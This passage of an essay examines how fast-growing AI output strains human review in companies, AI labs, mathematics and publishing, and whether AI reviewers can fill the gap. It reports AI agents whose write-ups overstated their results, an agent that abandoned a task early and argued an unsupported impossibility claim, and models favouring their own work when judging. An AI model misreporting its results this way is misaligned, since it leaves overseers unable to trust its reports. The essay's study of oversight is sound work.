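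Although reverts made up a smaller share of changes, the average developer produced about 1.4 times as many as before. A customer who keeps running into faults won't care that the share fell. The study also did not include the company's records of outages and other incidents.

Engineers also learn how the rest of the system works by reviewing each other's code, and revert rates don't measure this benefit. If they stop reviewing, the company may notice only when something breaks and nobody knows how to repair it.

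### Open-source AI projects

This was only one company, and it may not be typical, since its managers have publicly ordered more output. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose testing whether researchers understand what their AI systems have made, examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 through June 2026.

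About 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI by the end of the study period. The true share is higher, since many AI tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183%.

Combining their monthly figures gives these rates of human review for merged pull requests:

| | January–March 2024 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 78% | 79% |
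| AI detected | – | 70% |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% | 22% |
| All merged pull requests | 76% | 69% |

Bodkin and colleagues classed 42 accounts as "very high-volume" because each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They used volume alone, so some of these accounts may use ordinary automation rather than AI. The 42 accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%, which lowered the overall review rate even though the largest group of pull requests got as much review as before.

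The overall fall also depends on which projects are sampled, because more than twice as many repositories were active in 2026 as in early 2024. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, the same calculation gives 76% in early 2024 and 78% in spring 2026. These established projects seem to have kept up their review coverage while AI use grew, unlike the company that ordered a doubling of output.

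Human review has become shallower, measured by comments per line. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments for every thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 where no AI was detected and 1.4 where it was. The decline was similar in the 332 established repositories.

Much of this decline comes from longer pull requests rather than fewer comments. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI grew by over 60%, from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1.

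A line of code may also need less attention than it used to. The counts include automatically generated files, and AI tools can write more code than necessary. In a GitClear analysis that Osmani discusses, heavy users of AI produced roughly four times as much code but delivered about a tenth more value. If that is typical, much of the extra code adds little to the product, but a reviewer still has to read it to find out which parts matter.

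### Inside the AI laboratories

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish a good deal about how much work those systems do but much less about who checks it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company described human review as a bottleneck.

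An engineer who spent five hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 40 hours a week to read eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic's engineers presumably don't spend that long, but the company gives no figures for how many hours they spend on review, what share of changes they read, or how often they approve a change without comment.

*Claude Code's AI Code Review and Karpathy's autoresearch* (logdew, 2026) gives one clue about the depth of review. It reports internal Anthropic data showing that only 16% of pull requests were getting substantive review when the company released its automated reviewer in March 2026. The tool leaves final approval to a person, so a company using it could report that a human had approved every change even if most of the close reading was automated.

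Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success if Claude had clearly done what the engineer asked without needing correction. This is useful evidence that Claude has become more capable, but we can infer little from it about review, because engineers who check the work less closely will also make fewer corrections. Part of any rise in this measure could therefore come from reduced scrutiny.

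By August 2026, Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, according to company figures cited by Bodkin and colleagues. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Before June, the figure was less than one.

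Running time is a poor guide to how much there is to review, because an agent may spend a whole night on a calculation that produces one number, or write thousands of lines of code in an hour. But the ratio does show how little human time is available for each hour of agent work. At 3.1 to 1, agents run for nearly 25 hours during each person's eight-hour day. If each of those hours needed ten minutes of checking, checking would take about half of a researcher's day, and at 20 minutes it would take all of it.

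OpenAI's researchers still intervene. In the six months before the report, they stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is supervision, in the sense used at the beginning, rather than review of a finished result. It is also weak evidence of how well the researchers understood the work, since someone can send an agent back to try again just because a test failed.

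In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. "Without help" means that nobody helped the agent do the task, but someone may still have checked the result. The improvement should make review more productive, since a researcher who reviews 100 attempts will now find 46 good ones instead of 23. But someone still has to identify the good ones, and if researchers respond by handing over three times as many tasks, they will have more to read than before.

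The results also varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring is a kind of checking, so OpenAI has already handed some of its review to agents that fail at about a fifth of such tasks.

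Both sets of success rates are also limited because OpenAI, in its September analysis, used an AI system to judge whether a task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks are probably the ones a human reviewer would have found hardest to judge.

Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher recalled that people were still reading the code only one or one and a half generations of models earlier. These are individual remarks, not measurements, and both researchers may work in unusually automated teams. Still, the remarks are more direct evidence about review than most published figures because they describe whether people read the work.

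Reviewers may also be getting less practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI help ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code, and were not significantly faster on average. If this holds outside the experiment, a company that relies on AI to write its code may have fewer engineers who can review it a few years later.

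### What it costs to judge mathematics

Mathematics has produced some of the clearest counts of how much review it takes to get a useful result. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that an automated checker narrowed the agent's output to 212 candidate solutions, which mathematicians then graded.

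| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidates that passed the automated check | 212 |
| Candidates that graders could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 |

The mathematicians therefore had to grade about three candidates for each correct one, and about 15 for each that answered the intended question. The other 50 correct solutions typically relied on a reading of the problem that made it trivial. A grader who could check a proof but didn't know what Erdős had meant might have passed all 63. Similarly, in the earlier example from kinetic theory, Lean accepted a statement that was only trivially true.

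More than half of the 13 problems already had published solutions that the database had missed. Experts had to spend more time finding those solutions, which was a separate task from checking the proofs.

Without the automated check, the mathematicians could have had to review as many as 54 attempts for each useful answer. The check saved them a great deal of work, but it still passed more than twice as many wrong solutions as correct ones. Models have improved considerably since then, so the share of useful answers is probably higher now. People also give them more problems.

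A major result gets much more attention. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had already checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts then examined it and accepted it in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

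Five experts reviewed this one result, even though a machine had already checked every step. They finished within weeks, while the referees of the Kepler conjecture took years, so the computer check probably saved them a lot of time. However, it could not establish whether OpenAI had credited the right people.

The committee is a poor model for reviewing ordinary results. The proof settled half of one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so leading experts had good reason to drop other work to check it. Few would do the same for one of the 212 Erdős candidates, most of which turned out to be wrong.

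### Research outside software and mathematics

For most other research, there are estimates of how much review AI output would need, but little data on how much it gets. Gusev and Bernal Neira's estimate, mentioned earlier, of 160 working days to review 53 potential papers and research programmes is based on two people's experience with their own tools.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, come closer to measuring what scientists do. They analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, which suggests that they gave harder work more attention.

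The other two-thirds may still have been checked. A scientist can read an answer carefully, find nothing wrong and move on, or test it in the laboratory without mentioning it in the chat. Some follow-ups aren't checks at all and only ask for clearer wording. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and a summary of a paper needs a different kind of checking from a new result. All three researchers work with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

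More importantly, these scientists were looking over work they had requested themselves, which is closer to an engineer testing their own code than to a colleague reviewing it. A scientist who has misunderstood the problem may ask the wrong question, get a good answer to it and see no reason to follow up.

The software figures may not carry over to research, because software companies have protections that most research groups lack. Automatic tests catch some of the mistakes that reviewers miss, and an engineer can often undo a bad change within minutes of finding it. A research group may spend months on experiments based on a false conclusion, and withdrawing the original report won't recover that time.

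## What happens when AI output grows faster than any possible hiring of reviewers?

If an organisation's review hours stay the same while its output rises to k times the old level, the average review time per item falls to 1/k of what it was. Hiring slows this decline, but stops it only if the number of reviewers grows as fast as output.

In a hypothetical laboratory, output doubles every four months and the reviewing staff doubles every year. At the start, each report gets eight hours of review.

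| Months | Output | Reviewers | Average review per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 hours |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4 hours |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 hours |
| 18 | 22.6 | 2.8 | 1 hour |
| 24 | 64 | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 36 | 512 | 8 | 7.5 minutes |

After two years the laboratory has 64 times the output and four times the reviewers, so each report gets one sixteenth of the review time. If the laboratory kept the eight-hour reviews, it could review only one report in 16.

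If output doubles every a months and reviewers double every b months, review time per item halves every ab ÷ (b − a) months, which here is six. After six months, review time would have fallen further than in the patent study. Much faster hiring changes this little. AAAI's committee nearly tripled in one year, but a laboratory that tripled its reviewers every year would still see review time halve about every eight and a half months. A tool that made every reviewer twice as fast would delay the decline by six months, but only once.

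Scientific publishing is growing much more slowly than this. Nee and colleagues found that submissions to arXiv between January and August 2026 were 26.8% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, submissions would double about every three years. Listings in mathematics rose by 33.5%. But some of the growth comes from people writing more papers rather than from new authors who could also review. The number of authors with at least ten mathematics submissions in those eight months rose by 170%, although such authors are still only about one in 200.

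AI laboratories are closer to the invented example. At Anthropic, code per engineer, a rough measure of output, has doubled about every eight months.

### Amdahl's law

When one part of a job gets faster, the remaining parts limit the whole. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ s)

Here r is the share of the original time spent on review, which hasn't sped up, and s is the speed-up of everything else.

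| Speed-up of production | Overall speed-up if review took 10% of the time | If it took 20% | If it took 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A project that used to spend a fifth of its time in review can finish at most five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. If production becomes a hundred times faster, review takes up 96% of the project's new total time.

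The law describes a single project. A laboratory can run many projects at once, but if it can review only 100 a month and insists on reviewing them all, it will finish at most 100 a month, no matter how many it starts.

An extreme case in mathematics came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down if an outside force drives the fluid. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Mathematicians were still working through the 166-page report a month later, when OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts. *Managing Verification Debt* notes that these were at different stages of verification and that OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

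Ordinary scientists see a milder version of this. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

Review is only one step that could hold research back. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law to AI progress as a whole, which computing power and real-world experiments may also limit. They expect rapid progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient, because those tasks may have few bottlenecks.

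### The growing reward for skipping review

As production speeds up, a laboratory that keeps review compulsory is limited to the pace of its reviewers and has more to gain by dropping the requirement. In the example where review took a fifth of the time, skipping it would originally have made projects 1.25 times as fast, compared with 26 times as fast after a hundredfold speed-up in production.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, analyse this pressure across the whole economy. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. More tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and they call this area the "runaway risk zone". The first AI products to spread widely, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, were outside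 it because people could check the results in seconds.

Catalini and colleagues argue that in this zone a company can rationally use unverified work, because it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. Suppose checking a result costs $20,000, and an unchecked result has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage, of which the company would pay $100,000. Checking saves the company an expected $5,000, so it is better off not checking. But checking saves society as a whole an expected $50,000, which is more than it costs. One of their remedies is to change liability rules so that the company pays for more of the damage.

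This argument is weaker for research that a laboratory uses only internally, since more of the harm from its mistakes falls on the laboratory itself. But a laboratory racing competitors may still skip review if it benefits immediately from moving faster and the damage appears years later.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI is taking over that work. If they are right, the invented laboratory could not count on finding enough experienced people to double its reviewing staff every year. They also think experts who record their knowledge to train AI systems help make themselves replaceable.

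### When a submission no longer shows how good the work is

Cheap production may cause trouble even if the number of submissions doesn't rise. Achim shows how in a mathematical model with three kinds of participant:

- Researchers know how good their own projects are and choose the scope of what they submit, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is. They want their work to establish as much scientific value as possible, after subtracting what it costs them to produce.
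- An editor can see a submission's scope but not its quality. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine work of each scope, and tries to get as much verified knowledge as possible from the reviewers' time.
- Reviewers are volunteers. They offer more time when they expect an hour of reviewing to contribute more to science.

When research takes a lot of effort to produce, an editor can infer something about its quality from its scope, because weak researchers gain too little from imitating strong ones to justify the effort. Suppose an ambitious project, of the kind the editor expects from strong researchers, would bring a weak researcher 3 more units of benefit than a modest one but require 5 more units of effort, measured on the same scale. The weak researcher will submit the modest project. If AI cuts the extra effort to 2 units, the weak researcher will submit the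 ambitious project instead, and the editor can no longer use scope to tell weak researchers from strong ones.

The editor can expect even more from strong researchers, which gives reviewers more material to check, or make imitation less rewarding by reviewing ambitious work less deeply and modest work more deeply than would otherwise be sensible. Both responses waste reviewers' time. Achim proves that preserving a fixed difference in benefit between the two kinds of submission would eventually take more reviewer time than any finite budget allows, so the editor has to narrow the difference and may end up treating everyone alike.

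Once research becomes easy enough to produce, making it even easier doesn't increase verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers may then volunteer fewer hours because each hour adds less verified knowledge than it used to, which causes a further loss. In one version of the model, if 1% more reviewer time would produce 0.5% more verified knowledge, this reduction in hours increases a 3% loss to about 4%.

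The decline may stop once the editor treats all researchers alike, because there is no distinction left to lose. It continues indefinitely if stronger research is also better suited to a broad project with a lighter review, because the editor still has a reason to treat the groups differently.

The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Cheaper production then never reduces verified knowledge or the time reviewers offer, and may increase both. The damage occurs because the editor can't tell good work from bad before assigning reviewers, so better information at that stage would help. Submission fees that rise with scope could also discourage imitation.

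The argument also relies on the assumptions that AI makes it almost effortless to broaden a project but doesn't turn a weak researcher into a strong one, that broader work takes more and more time to verify, and that AI doesn't make it easier for reviewers to spare time. Achim shows separately, though, that better verification technology would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer.

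Some evidence suggests that surface features have become less informative. Achim cites a 2025 study in *Science* which found that more sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of publication for manuscripts written without AI help, but a worse chance for those written with it. The finding concerns writing style, not scope, but an editor who used polish as a rough guide to quality would now be misled.

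The model gives no estimate of how far the time and money needed for production must fall before verified knowledge starts to decline. That decline wouldn't necessarily leave society worse off, because researchers would spend less time and money on production.

The mechanism is probably weaker inside a laboratory than at a journal. Quality is easier to observe because a research director knows the staff and can look at their past work, and the reviewers are paid employees who can't simply withdraw. But Achim assumes that researchers know how good their own work is. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that publishing relies on authors having checked their work before anyone else sees it. A researcher who forwards an agent's report without reading it knows no more about its quality than the editor does.

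### When worse review attracts more submissions

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) also studies authors who know something about their work that the journal doesn't, but the problem it examines comes from the number of submissions. In its model, a prestigious journal has a fixed number of places. Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are and submit only if the expected reward exceeds the cost. If publication is worth five times the cost of submission, authors submit when they think they have at least a 20% chance of acceptance. If the cost halves, a 10% chance is enough.

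The additional papers force editors to overwork their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones, so decisions become less accurate. A mediocre paper then has a better chance of being accepted by luck, which encourages more authors to submit one and adds to the reviewers' load. A temporary surge in submissions can therefore affect review for some time after it ends.

More submissions can help a journal by giving it more papers to choose from. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation by Tan and colleagues in which a journal's quality rose with the number of submissions until the system became saturated, and then fell.

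An editor can protect reviewers by rejecting weak papers without review. Bergstrom and Gross found that this helped authors, readers and reviewers when there was only one prestigious journal. But several journals usually share the same reviewers. Each journal gets the full benefit of an additional review but bears only part of the harm from tiring reviewers out, so all of them send out too many papers. Research teams that share a pool of internal reviewers have the same incentive to overuse them.

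Bergstrom and Gross think paying reviewers could break the cycle, since a journal could then raise wages to attract more good reviewers when submissions increased. That works only while there are qualified people to attract. At the growth rates in the invented example, a laboratory would soon run out of them whatever wage it offered.

The feedback cycle isn't inevitable. NeurIPS grew fivefold without a clear loss of consistency, though it also recruited many more reviewers. In the models of Achim and of Bergstrom and Gross, the underlying quality of the research or the researcher is fixed. If AI made the average submission substantially better, some of the extra reviewing would be worthwhile.

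### Errors that stay hidden in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Some of its mistakes are harder to notice than those in ordinary engineering. If a code change crashes a website, users complain within minutes. But researchers who wrongly conclude that a test can detect when a model is deceiving them may not discover their mistake by using it. The test will find nothing wrong with a deceptive model, which is the same result a good test would give for an honest one.

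Other researchers may build on the mistake in the meantime. If each of a group of unreviewed findings has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and a conclusion needs all of them to be right, the chance that its whole basis is sound falls quickly:

| Findings the conclusion depends on | All sound, if each has a 10% chance of error | All sound, if review cuts this to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
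| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |

These error rates are invented, and real findings are rarely so independent. Some conclusions would still hold if one supporting result were wrong. But if several findings share a faulty assumption, correcting it may mean reviewing all the work that depends on them. *Managing Verification Debt* warns in particular about findings that support one another in a circle, which can look like independent confirmation.

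Recent tests suggest that agents' conclusions need expert checking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers for their main research questions. Each question went to a team of AI agents, which had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had supplied the questions then reviewed what the agents wrote.

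One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on, since its predictions may then be unreliable.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faulty computing equipment, but the authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

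In the detector project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using data with artificial changes. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. If others had believed the agent, they might have stopped looking for a detector and never found out that it was wrong.

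In the persona project, the agent planned to spend about 40 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours, when early results looked promising. David Africa, one of the reviewers, thought the traits it had chosen to study seemed hand-picked and that one of its measures might be circular.

Agents reviewing the work had found many of the same problems. But they listed serious flaws alongside minor ones and were more lenient than the human experts. The agents doing the research mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

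Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes experts days, and these reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the same questions. The agents used less than half of the $3,000, so a few days of an expert's time could easily have cost more than the AI model, not counting the cost of the experiments. The writing also made the reviewers' work harder. Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", even after the team had asked for a more readable version.

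The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their design and interpretation. The team repeated the detector project with another company's model and found mostly the same failures, although that model did use some real data.

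*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a clearer measure of success, run by the research group Epoch AI. Recent models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

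Epoch could correct these claims because it could measure each technique's gain and compare it with the human one. Alignment researchers often have no such measurement, so if an agent overstates how well it has understood a model's motives, the reviewer has to examine the reasoning and perhaps design a new experiment.

These models are no longer the most capable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. In research tasks, they still relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Models are improving quickly and will make fewer such mistakes, but the total number of errors can still rise. If output grows 64-fold while the error rate falls by 90%, there will be more than six times as many errors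 to find.

### If nobody uses most of the output

One reply is that most outputs don't need review, because people will rely on only a few of them. Research has always produced discarded drafts, failed experiments and unread papers. *Managing Verification Debt* supports part of this reply. An unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional, and trying to verify everything would bring research to a halt. The paper proposes "decision gates", where someone must either check the claims that the next stage depends on or explicitly accept the risk of going ahead.

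Reviewing just the results in use works indefinitely only if the number of those results grows no faster than the number of reviewers. After two years, the invented laboratory can fully review about 6% of its reports, so it has enough reviewers if it relies on only 5%. But if output and staff keep growing at their current rates, six months later it can review only about 3%. If it still relies on 5% of its reports, it has a shortage again.

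That may happen where people are the only users, since they can read and apply only so much. It is less likely where agents build on one another's results, because an agent can rely on hundreds of earlier findings in a day. Gusev and Bernal Neira also object that much of their agents' output was too good to ignore. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so setting the rest aside might lose useful results.

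Choosing which results to use also takes some review, and careless choices can favour mistakes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 unreviewed results are sound and 100 are wrong. Suppose also that 10 of the sound results look exciting and 20 of the wrong ones do, perhaps because errors easily produce surprising answers. Then two-thirds of the exciting results are wrong, compared with a tenth of the whole set. A laboratory that picked the exciting results would need to review them more carefully than it would an average result.

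It is also hard to require a review before every use of a result. A team that builds on a positive result usually knows it is doing so and can stop to check, but a team that reads that an approach has failed may work on something else without recording a decision that someone could review. An agent's mistaken claim that no detector can exist would probably influence research in this way.

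## Can AI reviewers replace the missing human ones?

The invented laboratory runs short of reviewers because its output grows with computing power, but it has to find and train human reviewers. The number of AI reviewers would grow with computing power too. A laboratory that runs 1,000 agents to produce research and 200 to check it has a review-to-production ratio of 1 to 5. If it buys ten times as many chips, it can run 10,000 agents to produce research and 2,000 to check it. The ratio holds at any speed, coverage can stay at 100%, and review no longer limits the overall speedup under Amdahl's law because it speeds up too.

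Human review is also not a very high standard to match. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors planted in papers, and the two NeurIPS committees disagreed about nearly a quarter of the submissions. An AI reviewer that did only as well would still be useful to an organisation with no human reviewers available. The case for AI reviewers therefore depends on how good their reviews are, and on whether many reviews together are much better than one.

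### A machine review for every paper

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the conference that nearly tripled its committee in a year. The organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

Simply asking a model for a review had given poor results in earlier studies, so the organisers split the job into stages. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined in turn each paper's main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. A second model checked the reviews for problems such as offensive language or a revealed author's name, and the organisers read the ones it flagged.

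The whole batch took less than 24 hours and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered. At two hours each, one human review of every paper would take about 46,000 hours, or 23 years of one person's working time.

Authors and committee members could then rate individual reviews on a five-point scale. They sent in 5,834 responses, about 2,000 of them on AI reviews. The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria. The table gives the largest differences in each direction.

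| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | Better by 0.67 points |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | Better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | Better by 0.54 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors of their own | Worse by 0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

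Among committee members who responded, 47% thought the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their assessment of the paper.

The pilot did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better decisions. Every paper got one, so there was no comparison group. The AI reviews also gave no scores or recommendations, and they did not replace any human reviewers. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because the reviews couldn't recommend rejection. The survey was voluntary, and a long, confidently worded review may seem more accurate than it is.

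Biswas and colleagues tested accuracy separately by planting 783 errors, one at a time, in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to review the paper. It did best on correctness errors, at 76%, and worst on problems with a paper's significance, at 45%. In some of those cases, an earlier stage had flagged the problem but the final review omitted it.

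These figures aren't comparable with the *BMJ* reviewers' one-third, though they look much better. A language model wrote the AAAI errors, and another model judged whether the reviews had found them. Mistakes that one model inserts may be unusually easy for another to spot. The test also didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored well.

### How good are the criticisms?

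Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, did count false alarms. They split the human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. They then asked 45 scientists in the relevant specialities to judge whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

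| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in 13 of the best human's. But the best human made more criticisms that were correct but trivial, so GPT-5.2 scored higher on the combined measure. For the other two models, the difference from the best human on that measure could be due to chance.

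The percentages don't measure how much each reviewer contributed. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to the top-rated humans' criticisms and 259 times to GPT-5.2's, so an author would have got about twice as many useful points from the best human. A higher limit for the AI reviewers might have narrowed this gap.

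The AI reviewers often made mistakes because they lacked knowledge of a field's normal practices. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not giving outsiders enough detail to repeat the analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the data, keeps that information internally and nobody expects authors to publish it. Other mistakes came from poor reading. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution paper for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

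The models also did work that people tend to skip, such as reading the authors' code. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct.

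Newer models may not be much better at this. Kim and colleagues turned their data into an automatic test that gives each model a combined score for how accurate its criticisms are and what share of the humans' best criticisms it also makes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 out of 100, about the same as Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4, lower than GPT-5.2. Its criticisms were very accurate, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the humans' best ones. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after this test.

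### Why ten similar reviewers aren't worth ten

Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two humans.

Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human ones about nine. One shared criticism is about 6% of the 16 possible pairs between two lists of four, but about 1% of the 81 possible pairs between two lists of nine.

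Coverage is easier to interpret. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three AI reviewers, built on models from different companies, together raised 46%. If each had an independent 27% chance of raising each criticism, three would have raised 1 − 0.73³, or 61%, and two would have raised about 47%. The three AI reviewers therefore covered about as much as two independent ones would have. Some points are hard for anyone to think of, so three humans might also have fallen short of 61%.

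Copies of a single model probably have even more in common. Suppose a report contains 100 errors and each reviewer finds 60 of them on average. In the first case below, the reviewers work independently. In the second, they are copies of one model, and there are 30 errors that no copy ever notices.

| Number of reviewers | Errors found if reviewers are independent | Errors found if all miss the same 30 |
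|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 84 | 69 |
| 3 | 94 | 70 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 |

Two independent reviewers find more errors than ten similar ones. Using more computing power to run a thousand extra copies would leave the total at 70, because they would only find errors that earlier copies had already found.

A similar limit applies when reviewers give scores and the organisation averages them. If r is the correlation between the reviewers' errors, then n reviewers are worth this many independent ones:

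n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than two.

The problem is worse when the same model produces and reviews the work. A careful AI researcher will check its report before submitting it and remove the 70 errors it can see. A copy of the same model then finds none of the remaining 30, so its review wrongly suggests that the work has no errors. An independent reviewer would find about 18 of those 30. A laboratory could therefore keep its ratio of AI reviewers to AI producers constant, as the case for AI review proposes, and the reviewers could still catch almost none of the errors that matter most.

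### Favouring their own work

Models may also be biased towards their own work. In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An organisation that let such a model choose between them would sometimes reject the better work.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models did not show less self-preference and sometimes showed more. But in Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), models with different trained personalities scored the same stories and favoured those from their own model family only slightly. Stories have no correct answer, so the bias may be different for research.

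Self-preference can occur simply because a model misses the faults in its own report and so scores it highly. Using another company's model as the reviewer should help, but Kim and colleagues' three reviewers came from three companies and still overlapped a good deal.

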